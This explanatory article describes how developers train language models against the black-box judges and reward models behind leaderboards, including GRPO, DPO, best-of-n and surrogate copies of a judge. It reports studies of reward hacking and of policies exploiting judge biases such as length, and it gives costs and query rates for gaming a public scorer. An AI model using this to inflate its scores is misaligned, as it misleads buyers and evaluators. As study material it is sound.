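# Training AI models directly against the black-box scorer behind a public leaderboard

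## Leaderboard judges and training rewards

A leaderboard for AI models is a public table that ranks models by their results on a common test. If the test has an answer key, a short program can mark the answers. Many chatbot tasks, such as giving medical advice, writing a cover letter or summarising a long document, have no answer key, so some organisers have a second AI model score every answer and rank the competing models by their average score. This is cheap and quick, but a developer who can send text to the grading model and see the scores can train a competing model on them. That model's rank may then reflect skill at getting high scores from the grader more than the quality of its answers.

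### Terms

A *scorer* is any model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Some scorers are *reward models*, which are trained specifically to score answers, usually using human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher number. Other scorers are *LLM judges*, general language models like those behind chatbots, given written instructions to grade an answer or pick the better of two.

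The *policy* is the language model being trained. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one. Training shifts those probabilities.

A developer with *black-box access* to a scorer can send it inputs and read its outputs. The developer cannot see its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, or compute its gradients, which would show how small changes would affect the score.

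*Reinforcement learning* is a family of training methods in which a model, called the policy, writes answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the highly rewarded answers more probable. This update, known as a policy gradient, needs only the rewards from the scorer, so black-box access is enough. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

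### One answer on a leaderboard and in a training loop

The organiser of a leaderboard sends a model a prompt, such as a question about whether two medicines are safe together, and the model writes an answer. A judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns a score, say 7 out of 10. The organiser averages this score with those for the model's answers to, say, 999 other prompts. The organiser then publishes the average, perhaps 7.2, as the model's *aggregate score* and ranks the models by it.

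Many judges compare answers instead of grading them singly. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows how these comparisons become a ranking. A judge reads a request and two responses without the systems' names, then reads them again with the responses in the opposite order. A system wins only if both readings favour it; otherwise, the result is a tie. The Bradley–Terry statistical model then converts the wins and ties into a strength score for each system, which determines its rank. In either format, the answers are not used after the leaderboard is published, and the model that wrote them is unchanged.

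The same judge can be used in a training loop. The developer sends the question about the medicines to the policy, which writes sixteen different answers, and the judge scores them all. A training algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The next time the question comes up, the policy writes somewhat different answers, and the judge scores those. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) used this set-up as its baseline, with sixteen answers per prompt, 12,519 medical prompts and five passes through the data. One run took about 1.0 million calls to the judge.

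| | On a leaderboard | In a training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inputs | The organiser picks the prompts; each model supplies its answers | The developer picks the prompts; the policy supplies the answers |
| How many scores the developer reads | Often one per submission | Up to a million or more per run |
| Per answer or aggregate | An average over all prompts | A separate score for every answer |
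| Whether the model changes in response | Not during the evaluation | After every batch of scores |
| Which comparison matters | Model against model, over many prompts | Answer against answer, on the same prompt |
| What an error costs | Random errors mostly cancel; a consistent bias can misplace a model | A consistent bias becomes something the policy learns to satisfy |

### Ranking models and ranking answers

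A judge can rank models correctly on a leaderboard even if it often misjudges individual answers, because the ranking depends on averages. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B to all 1,000 prompts, and the judge picks the better answer only 60% of the time, making its mistakes at random. A's expected win rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the judge will almost certainly rank A first even though about 400 of its verdicts are wrong.

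It is even possible for most verdicts to be wrong and the ranking right. Here are two models on five prompts, with the true quality of each answer and the judge's score, both out of 10:

| Prompt | Quality, A | Quality, B | Judge, A | Judge, B | Judge favours the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | No |
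| 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | No |
| Average | 6.8 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1 of 5 |

The judge correctly ranks A above B because one large, accurate gap outweighs four small mistakes. Using the same judge to choose an answer for each prompt would give an average quality of 6.2, which is worse than always taking A's answer. On the last four prompts, the judge's choices average 5.5, while choosing at random would average 6.0. A training algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt would therefore push towards the worse answer on four of the five prompts.

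Because training takes many steps, purely random errors by the judge tend to average out there too, and their main effect is to slow learning. Systematic errors accumulate. If a judge overrates long answers, for example, every update pushes the policy toward longer ones. The policy then starts to write answers that did not exist when the judge's makers checked it against human judgments, so that check is weak evidence that its scores are accurate on the new answers. A judge used in training has to rank answers to the same prompt correctly, and keep doing so as the answers change.

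Current judges do not reliably meet even the easier standard. Han and Kim had five of them re-judge 4,000 comparisons among nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Every judge had low agreement with individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two inexpensive judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, still came close to the human ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 (1 means an identical order). GPT-6 Luna's tau was only 0.17, and on 16 of the 23 system pairs with a clear human preference, its verdicts did not settle on the human choice even when up to 100 were used. Han and Kim had preregistered a prediction that the median tau would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Their human reference is one vote per comparison, so some of the low agreement on single verdicts is voter noise,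 and nine systems is a small sample.

How good a judge looks also depends on the systems it ranks. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), on the evaluation of search systems, points out that a judge can more easily get a high rank correlation when the systems differ widely, even if it cannot tell the best few apart. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), on the same field, recommends checking agreement on individual labels as well as on rankings.

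### When good-looking scores pick poor answers

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this gap on real answers. It studied *best-of-n selection*, in which a system writes n answers to a prompt and a scorer picks the one to keep. Landesberg took 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four candidate answers each, three from Llama 3.3 70B under two instructions and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the dataset.

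With all answers pooled, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47, a level at which, Landesberg writes, teams often assume that a judge is safe to optimise against. Among answers to the same prompt the correlation was 0.27. The decisive figure is what Landesberg calls recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of the best possible picks − quality of random picks)

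It came to 21.0%. GPT-5 found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, against 25% for a blind guess.

Much of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Every model answers some prompts poorly, and both the judge and the reference give those answers low scores. This raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about twenty distinct scores, so 67% of the pairs within a prompt were ties. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to every set, the pooled correlation rose to 0.82, though the judge was no better at telling the close candidates apart.

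Part of the problem is how the judge is asked. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which of two answers was better, rather than scoring each separately, cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a stricter test that judged every pairing of four candidates, direct comparison did worse than separate scores for both judges Landesberg tried (on 100 and 40 prompts). Results also varied by judge. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, though all five judges had a higher correlation when prompts were pooled than within prompts. A weak result from one judge therefore doesn't show that judges in general are weak. Landesberg ran no training and extends the findings from selection to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

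An older experiment did include training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues asked which quick test of a reward model best predicts the quality of the policy it trains. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 pairs of answers with human votes and 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. To find out which of its metrics predicted policy quality, they trained the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, once with each of nine well-regarded reward models.

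All nine training runs followed the same procedure. The small model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" answer and another, from a randomly drawn rank, became the "rejected" one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to favour the chosen answers. Frick and colleagues put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena with three unaltered Llama models and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

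Five of the nine trained models scored above the untrained model's 1178 on the Arena scale, and the best reached 1216. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, too close to 1178 to call a decline. Pairwise accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which the reward model favours the answer that people favoured, was the best predictor of these results. A reward model's ability to rank whole models correctly had almost no correlation with the results.

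One of the nine, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, is close to the worked example above. It ranked 20 language models in nearly the same order as human voters, with a rank correlation of 0.95. On single pairs it agreed with people 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the model trained on its scores ended at 1173. Its rank correlation would make it a good leaderboard judge, but it added nothing as a training signal. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a web article on the same work, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be the better metric for training and rank correlation the better one for evaluation.

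Nine reward models and one small policy are too small a sample to settle the question. DPO as used here also trains on a fixed set of answers, which gives the policy less chance to drift towards a scorer's blind spots than reinforcement learning does. Frick and colleagues did find a hint of that danger. A reward model's score on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average score did, and they suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

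### Why one tool serves both uses

People can still use the same scorer for evaluation and training, because in both jobs it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. A developer who has written the code to evaluate a model with a judge already has most of the code to train it with that judge.

Rubrics have made leaderboard judges and training rewards even more alike. A *rubric* is a checklist written for one prompt, with a weight for each criterion. For the question about the medicines, it might include "names the interaction" and "advises the reader to call a pharmacist". An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that misses only the last criterion scores 0.8. Benchmarks in medicine, law, finance and long-form writing now grade this way. The same score can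 serve as a training reward, and Rezaei and colleagues describe rubric-based reinforcement learning as "increasingly becoming the default recipe" for tasks without an answer key.

The largest developers train on judges too, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists recent cases. DeepSeek-V4's training uses a rubric-guided judge in place of single-number reward models, and the policy itself acts as the judge. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a judge that writes a rubric and then runs a tournament between candidate answers.

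Some studies use the same model as both a training judge and the benchmark grader. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics under five judges and graded every result on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. GPT-4o-mini was both one of the five training judges and the HealthBench grader. With the rubrics held fixed, the final score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending only on the training judge, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model.

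Access to a scorer is rarely the obstacle to training against it. Anyone can pay to query GPT-4o-mini, though its weights are not public. Some reward models are free to query. NVIDIA's page for *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, which it describes as a "Leaderboard topping reward model supporting RLHF", offers a "Free Endpoint". This is a web address to which a program can send a conversation of up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and get back "One Single Float", a decimal number. The endpoint does not itself rank anyone's chatbot, but it shows how easily a caller can get a reward signal when a scorer's operator puts it online.

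### What rides on the score, and when training on it is improper

A leaderboard ranking is a selling point, as NVIDIA's wording shows, and it helps buyers and researchers choose a model. Developers also choose scorers based on published results before starting training runs that, according to Frick and colleagues, can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Some published scores measure safety. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, turns the verdicts of evaluator models into a safety grade. If a developer had trained a model on those verdicts, a customer could take a better grade to mean fewer harmful answers, even though the model had partly learned what the evaluators let through.

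People who build models disagree about whether such training is improper. On one view it is ordinary development, because a score worth publishing measures something worth having, and a developer who raises it has improved the product. Frick and colleagues note that most language models are already optimised against a judge or a reward model. This view depends on higher scores reflecting real improvement, and there is some evidence that they can. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with a reward model that had no access to the correct answers, then tested it against the answer key. Accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards changed the result by only 0.65 points, which is within noise. However, the reward model is their own company's product, and mathematics is a favourable case because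 answers are right or wrong. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the reward model was overconfident, with an average estimate of 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct.

The opposing view is that a score stops being a useful measurement once a model is trained on it, whether or not quality improves. After the policy has adapted to a particular judge, that judge's score reflects both real improvement and preferences the policy has picked up, and the two can't be separated from the score alone. One such preference is for longer answers. In four of the training runs by Liu and colleagues, the average answer grew from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. When they added a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run, answers shrank to less than half their previous length and the score did not fall.

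Several teams that train on judges follow this rule in their own experiments. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of job search, uses a judge from a different model family for its main results to guard against what it calls "trainer-evaluator inflation". *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy "learning to cater to the training judge's preferences" and has a second, stronger judge grade the policy's answers every 20 training steps. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is a sign of reward hacking. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) tests its policy on unseen prompts but uses the same judge for training and testing, and concedes that it lacks the cross-judge measurements needed to establish the judge's reliability.

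These teams don't object to training on a judge, only to reporting that judge's score as the result, which narrows the disagreement a good deal. In its own paper, a developer can easily fix this by naming the training judge and using a different one for the results. On a public leaderboard, the organiser reports the score, usually without knowing who trained on what. The argument that such training is ordinary development is also weaker there, even if every gain is real, because a leaderboard compares entrants. If one developer trained on a million of the judge's scores and another on none, the gap between their averages depends partly on that access.

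## Training a model with nothing but scores

Developers who own their scorer could look inside it, but they usually train on its scores alone, as a developer with black-box access must. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithms, in which the reinforcement-learning step uses the reward model only to score each answer.

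### Why the scorer's weights are unnecessary

A policy has parameters, written θ, which are the weights that training changes. For a prompt x, it gives each possible answer y a probability π(y|x). If r(x, y) is the score of that answer, the expected reward J is the average score of the policy's answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y)

To improve the policy, the developer needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which gives the effect on J of a small change in each parameter. Only the probabilities depend on θ. The score of a given answer stays the same whatever the policy's parameters are, so it acts as a constant:

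∇J = Σ r(x, y) · ∇π(y|x)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because it runs over every possible answer. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π / π, gets round the problem. Rearranged, it gives ∇π = π · ∇log π, and substituting that into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

E stands for the average over answers that the policy writes. The equation, called the *policy-gradient identity*, replaces a sum that is impossible to compute with an average that a developer can estimate from a sample. The policy writes some answers, the scorer returns a number for each, and the developer multiplies each number by that answer's ∇log π and averages the results. The developer's own model computes the log-probability of each token, and these add up to the log-probability of the answer.

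The identity is older than language models. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) derives it in this form and lists several names for it, including REINFORCE. It also describes related problems, such as tuning a queue or choosing experiments on a system with unknown workings. The method needs a distribution to sample from and a function to evaluate. The function doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can return a whole-number grade or a pass/fail verdict.

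A policy with two possible answers illustrates the identity. Answer A scores 7 and B scores 3. A single parameter θ sets the probability of A through the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), so both answers have probability 0.5 at θ = 0. The expected reward is 3 + 4p, and its slope with respect to θ is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 at θ = 0. The identity gives the same result. ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the average of score times ∇log π is 0.5 × 7 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 × (−0.5) = 1.75 − 0.75 = 1.

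Single samples are much less accurate than that average. If the policy writes A, the estimate is 3.5, and if it writes B, the estimate is −1.5. Subtracting a constant, known as a *baseline*, from every score makes single samples much more accurate. With a baseline of 5, A gives (7 − 5) × 0.5 = 1 and B gives (3 − 5) × (−0.5) = 1, so either sample gives the average exactly. Samples from real policies never match the average this well, but a constant baseline doesn't bias the estimate. The probabilities always sum to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero, and so does the baseline's contribution.

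With the scorer's weights, a developer could in principle trace how a small change in the answer changes the score. In simple numerical examples, this often gives less noisy gradient estimates than scores alone, according to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*. But it requires a smooth path from the policy's parameters to the score, and text is made of discrete tokens, which break that path. For language models, a developer therefore loses little by having only black-box access. The main burden is the number of samples needed.

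The scorer returns one number for a whole answer, even if the first paragraph is good and the second is wrong, but that seems to be enough for this kind of training. REINFORCE and its relatives apply that number to every token, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common alternative, trains a second network to estimate the value of partial answers. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared the two on human-preference tasks, and plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across all the datasets and models tested.

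Scores alone are also enough to train a model when the scorer is an LLM judge. In 2025, *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* reported using only judge scores to train a helper model that raised another model's ratings without changing that model. It also reported that the effect transferred to judges not used in the training.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection, the method that Landesberg studied, is the simplest use of the scores and involves no training at all.

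*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares best-of-n with methods that change a model's weights. Best-of-n can only return answers that the original policy wrote, which limits how far the output can move from that policy for a fixed n. The chance of finding a rare kind of answer grows with n. If the policy writes that kind 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one is about 15% in 16 draws and about 63% in 100.

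A best-of-n system needs the scorer every time it answers, so the developer loses the improvement if access ends. On a leaderboard with 1,000 prompts, a best-of-16 system would need 16,000 scores during the evaluation itself.

### Fine-tuning on the top-scoring answers

To make the improvement permanent, the developer can train the policy on its own best answers. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one the scorer rates highest. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of each token in the kept answers, as if an expert had written them. The developer can repeat the process with the new policy.

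At the first update, this is equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for kept answers and 0 for discarded ones. From four answers scoring 3, 5, 5 and 7, training uses only the 7 and loses the information that the 3 was worse than the 5s. The developer also has to choose the best answer to each prompt separately, because when most of the variation in scores lies between prompts, as in Landesberg's data, keeping the top quarter of all answers would mostly select answers to prompts that get high scores anyway.

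Wahi points out that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a model on a scorer's mistakes, even if nobody has identified them. For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers have a feature that the scorer overrates so much that an answer with it always beats one without it. With eight answers per prompt, the top answer will have the feature on 57% of prompts. If fine-tuning on those top answers reproduces that rate, the top answers in the second round will have it on 99.9% of prompts. Real scorers are rarely so consistent and fine-tuning is rarely so exact, but the feature would still become more common.

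### Preference pairs for DPO

Direct preference optimisation usually trains a model on human choices between pairs of answers, but those choices can come from a scorer instead, as in the nine training runs by Frick and colleagues.

The mathematics starts from a compromise. The developer wants a high expected reward but doesn't want the policy to change too much, so the aim is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL divergence

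*KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy has moved from the one it started as, here written π₀. It is the average of log(π / π₀) over the trained policy's answers, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how heavily the change counts against the policy. The best possible policy for this aim, π*, has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each answer's original probability grows or shrinks according to its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With β = 2, a two-point lead multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the lower-scoring one by e, about 2.7.

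Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But for two answers to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, it cancels out:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]

The right-hand side contains only the policy's own probabilities. DPO puts it into the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that leaderboards use to turn wins into rankings, and trains the policy to make the marked preferences likely. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the quantity to minimise is

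loss = −log σ( β log[π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − β log[π(d|x) / π₀(d|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function from the earlier example. Before training, π and π₀ are the same, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a 7 against a 3 counts the same as a 7 against a 6. The four answers scoring 3, 5, 5 and 7 give up to five usable pairs, because the two 5s are tied. The developer collects all the scores before training starts and can then train without the scorer. Frick and colleagues' design, with 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, needs 128,000 scores per reward model. However, the scores cover only the starting policy's answers. Once the policy has changed, its new answers have no scores unless the developer collects another round.

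### Group-relative reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) follows the training loop described earlier, with a new group of answers, often 8 or 16, to score for every prompt. The developer converts each score into an *advantage*, which shows how the answer compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones.

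If a group of four answers scores 3, 5, 5 and 7, the mean is 5 and the differences from it are −2, 0, 0 and +2. Their squares average 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41. Dividing the differences by 1.41 gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the answer that scored 7 more likely and the one that scored 3 less likely, and the two 5s contribute nothing.

The group mean is the baseline from the policy-gradient derivation. REINFORCE leave-one-out, a close relative of GRPO, compares each answer's score with the mean score of the others and skips the division. Its advantages for this group are −2.67, 0, 0 and +2.67, which push the model in the same direction as GRPO's. The method outperformed PPO, DPO and a form of filtered fine-tuning in the *Back to Basics* experiments.

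Subtracting the mean removes differences in average score between prompts. A judge that scores medical questions harshly and cover letters generously gives GRPO the same signal as one that treats both alike. The division also removes the scale, so a group scoring 4.9, 5, 5 and 5.1 gets the same advantages as the group above, and a 0.2-point gap that may be meaningless has as much influence as a four-point gap. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division partly for this reason.

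Developers usually limit each update as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO on scores from LLM judges. They clipped the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one at 0.8 and 1.3, so moving the ratio past the limit in the favoured direction has no further benefit in training. GRPO can also include a KL penalty, which they left out by default because it hadn't improved their results. Both controls use only the policy's own probabilities, so they need no extra information from the scorer.

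### Coarse, pairwise and noisy feedback

In the worked example, each of the four answers had its own fairly precise score. Many scorers provide less information. The table shows how GRPO's advantages change if the scorer reports only whether each of those answers reaches a pass mark.

| Feedback on the four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Full scores: 3, 5, 5, 7 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Pass mark of 6: 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
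| Pass mark of 4: 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
| Pass mark of 2: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Pass/fail feedback still works, but it hides differences between answers on the same side of the pass mark. With a pass mark of 6, the two middling answers get the same reward as the worst one. With a pass mark of 2, all four answers pass, so the policy learns nothing from them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with unreliable checkers, notes that groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker is correct, and that a method called DAPO filters them out.

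How often every answer in a group gets the same score depends on the difficulty of the prompt. With eight independent answers graded pass or fail, this happens less than 1% of the time if the policy passes half the time, 43% of the time if it passes 10% of the time, and 92% of the time if it passes 1% of the time. Coarse scores therefore waste the most queries on prompts that are far too hard or far too easy for the policy. Ties are also a problem for best-of-n and DPO, because a tie gives no basis for choosing between answers.

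A developer can sometimes recover the detail lost when a judge gives only whole-number scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues used judges that scored from 0 to 9, and trained on the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If a judge assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4. This requires access to the judge's output probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. Without them, a developer can query the judge several times and average the results if its scores vary between runs, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of queries.

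*Pairwise feedback*, in which the scorer returns only which of two answers is better, suits DPO best. Two answers and one comparison make a training pair, so 8,000 prompts need as few as 8,000 comparisons. Best-of-16 selection takes 15 comparisons if the winner of each is compared with the next answer. GRPO needs a number for each answer, and Liu, Yu and colleagues used the share of the other answers in the group that it beat. A group of eight then needs 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders, instead of eight separate scores. Training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, and they didn't attempt larger pairwise runs. Comparing every answer with one fixed reference answer would take only eight queries per group, but two answers that both beat the reference would tie.

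Noisy feedback affects selection and training differently. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a study of a small model on school mathematics, explains why. Training averages noisy rewards over a group before each update, whereas best-of-n picks the single answer with the highest score. Candidates are closest together at the top of the ranking, so best-of-n often picks the answer whose score was raised most by noise.

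Most experiments on noise in training use mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answers and researchers can add errors to the results. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gave full reward to 10% of wrong answers and none to 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so right answers still earn more, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. With corrections based on the known error rates, models trained with GRPO came close to the average score of models trained on clean rewards across six mathematics benchmarks.

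*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the wider claim that this kind of training tolerates noise. It argues that an earlier result looked good mainly because the supposedly noisy dataset still contained many correct answers. On a dataset without that flaw, two stabilising techniques more advanced than plain GRPO did no better than it. The paper also objects that the usual corrections for noise assume that errors are independent and occur at known rates.

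The difference between random and systematic errors may reconcile the two findings. Random errors partly cancel out, while a mistake in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. An LLM judge probably makes both kinds of error. Repeated queries can average away the random part but not a consistent preference. *Checking the Checkers* says that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives".

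### How many scores a run needs

The number of queries varies much more between methods than the mathematics might suggest.

| Method | When it needs the scorer | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Every time the system answers | 1,000 prompts, 16 answers each | 16,000 per evaluation |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Before each round of training | 8,000 prompts, 16 answers each | 128,000 per round |
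| DPO | Before training | Frick and colleagues' design | 128,000 |
| GRPO | Throughout training | Liu, Yu and colleagues' longest runs | About 1.2 million or 9.8 million |

There are two figures for GRPO because the published settings are ambiguous. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a "global batch size" of 1,024 and eight answers per prompt, but they don't say whether 1,024 is the number of answers or prompts. If it is the number of answers, the run used 1,200 × 1,024 scores, or about 1.2 million. If it is the number of prompts, the total is eight times larger, about 9.8 million.

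Training toolkits differ on whether batch size counts prompts or answers. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* counts answers, dividing the effective batch size by the number of answers per prompt to get the number of prompts. Liu, Yu and colleagues used verl, whose documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* defines the global batch size as a number of prompts and multiplies it by the answers per prompt to get the total number of answers. On that definition, each step scored 8,192 answers, and 9.8 million is the right figure.

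The reported running time also fits the larger figure. The full run took around 120 hours, or six minutes per step, with 32 GPUs set aside for the reasoning judges. At only 1,024 answers per step, each of those GPUs would have completed about one judgment every 11 seconds, which is very slow for judges of four to eight billion parameters that can process many requests at once. At 8,192 answers, each GPU would have completed one every 1.4 seconds. Neither check is conclusive, because the paper may not use the toolkit's definition and other parts of the system could have caused delays, but both make 9.8 million more likely.

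Rezaei and colleagues got GRPO to work with far fewer scores than this, using about 1.0 million judge calls. Stopping early would also have saved some queries. But in Liu, Yu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the steepest gains as measured by a separate judge began only after 700 to 1,000 steps, when training had already used about 5.7 to 8.2 million scores.

At a tenth of a US cent per score, 9.8 million scores would cost about $9,800, which many companies could afford. The volume would be harder to hide, because it averages about 23 scores a second for five days. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran their own judges, but a developer using someone else's scorer would have to send all of that traffic through the operator's servers, where the operator could block it with a quota.

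## Training on a copy of the scorer

A developer with a limited number of queries to the black-box scorer can record the prompts, answers and scores, then train its own model on them to imitate the scorer. This model is called a *surrogate scorer*. The developer then trains the policy against the surrogate, which it can query as often as its hardware allows.

### Why a query limit does not limit training

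The developer first collects prompts and answers, then uses the black-box scorer to score each answer. The answers can come from any models, including ones unrelated to the policy.

Next, the developer trains the surrogate to predict those scores. If they are whole numbers, ordinary supervised fine-tuning is enough. A language model reads a prompt and an answer and learns to output the recorded number. If the black-box scorer only picks winners, the surrogate learns to give the winner w a higher number than the loser l by minimising a loss of the same form as DPO's:

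loss = −log σ( s(x, w) − s(x, l) )

where s is the surrogate's score. The loss is 0.69 if the surrogate scores both answers equally, 0.13 if it puts the winner two points ahead and 2.13 if it puts the loser two points ahead. A surrogate of this kind is a reward model that learns from another scorer instead of from people.

Finally, the developer trains the policy with GRPO or another method, using the surrogate's scores. This stage needs no more queries to the original scorer.

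A query limit caps the number of labels a developer can collect from the scorer, but not how much it can train a model against the copy. The largest published experiment of this kind, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, used about 164,000 labelled examples. Its longest policy runs probably used about 9.8 million scores from the copy, or 60 for every label. At a tenth of a US cent each, the labels would cost $164. A developer could collect them in a month by sending one query every 16 seconds, and could reuse them for any number of training runs.

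Fewer labels still give a rough copy. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) built small surrogates using roughly 300 to 2,000 queries. The better of these agreed with GPT-5.4 on 77% to 78% of answer pairs and with a dedicated reward model on 84%. The paper did not train a policy on the surrogates.

### Two sources of error

A surrogate can overrate an answer because it copied the scorer badly, or because it correctly copied one of the scorer's mistakes:

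surrogate's score − quality = (surrogate's score − scorer's score) + (scorer's score − quality)

Suppose an answer deserves a 4, the black-box scorer gives it a 7, and the surrogate gives it a 9. Of the surrogate's five excess points, three come from the original scorer's error and two from errors in copying it. Training on the surrogate rewards all five equally, but only the first three would help on a leaderboard. A policy will therefore rank well with poor answers if it mainly exploits the original scorer's errors, but will do badly if it mainly exploits copying errors.

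Errors in the surrogate are hard to detect in advance because the recorded answers cover only part of what a policy might write. Suppose all the recorded answers have between 100 and 400 words, and in this range the scorer gives one extra point for every 100 words. A surrogate can learn this rule and match every recorded score. But if the scorer marks down answers over 500 words, the recorded scores won't show it. A policy trained against the surrogate will keep writing longer answers, and the surrogate's scores will keep rising after the real ones have started to fall.

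*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of judges for creative writing, also distinguishes a judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed pairs of human-written stories from its agreement on pairs written by a changing policy. A scorer doesn't necessarily get worse as the policy changes. In the mathematics experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps. They could check this at every step because they had an answer key, but a developer that has used up its queries can't check a surrogate in the same way.

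### Copying gpt-oss-120b

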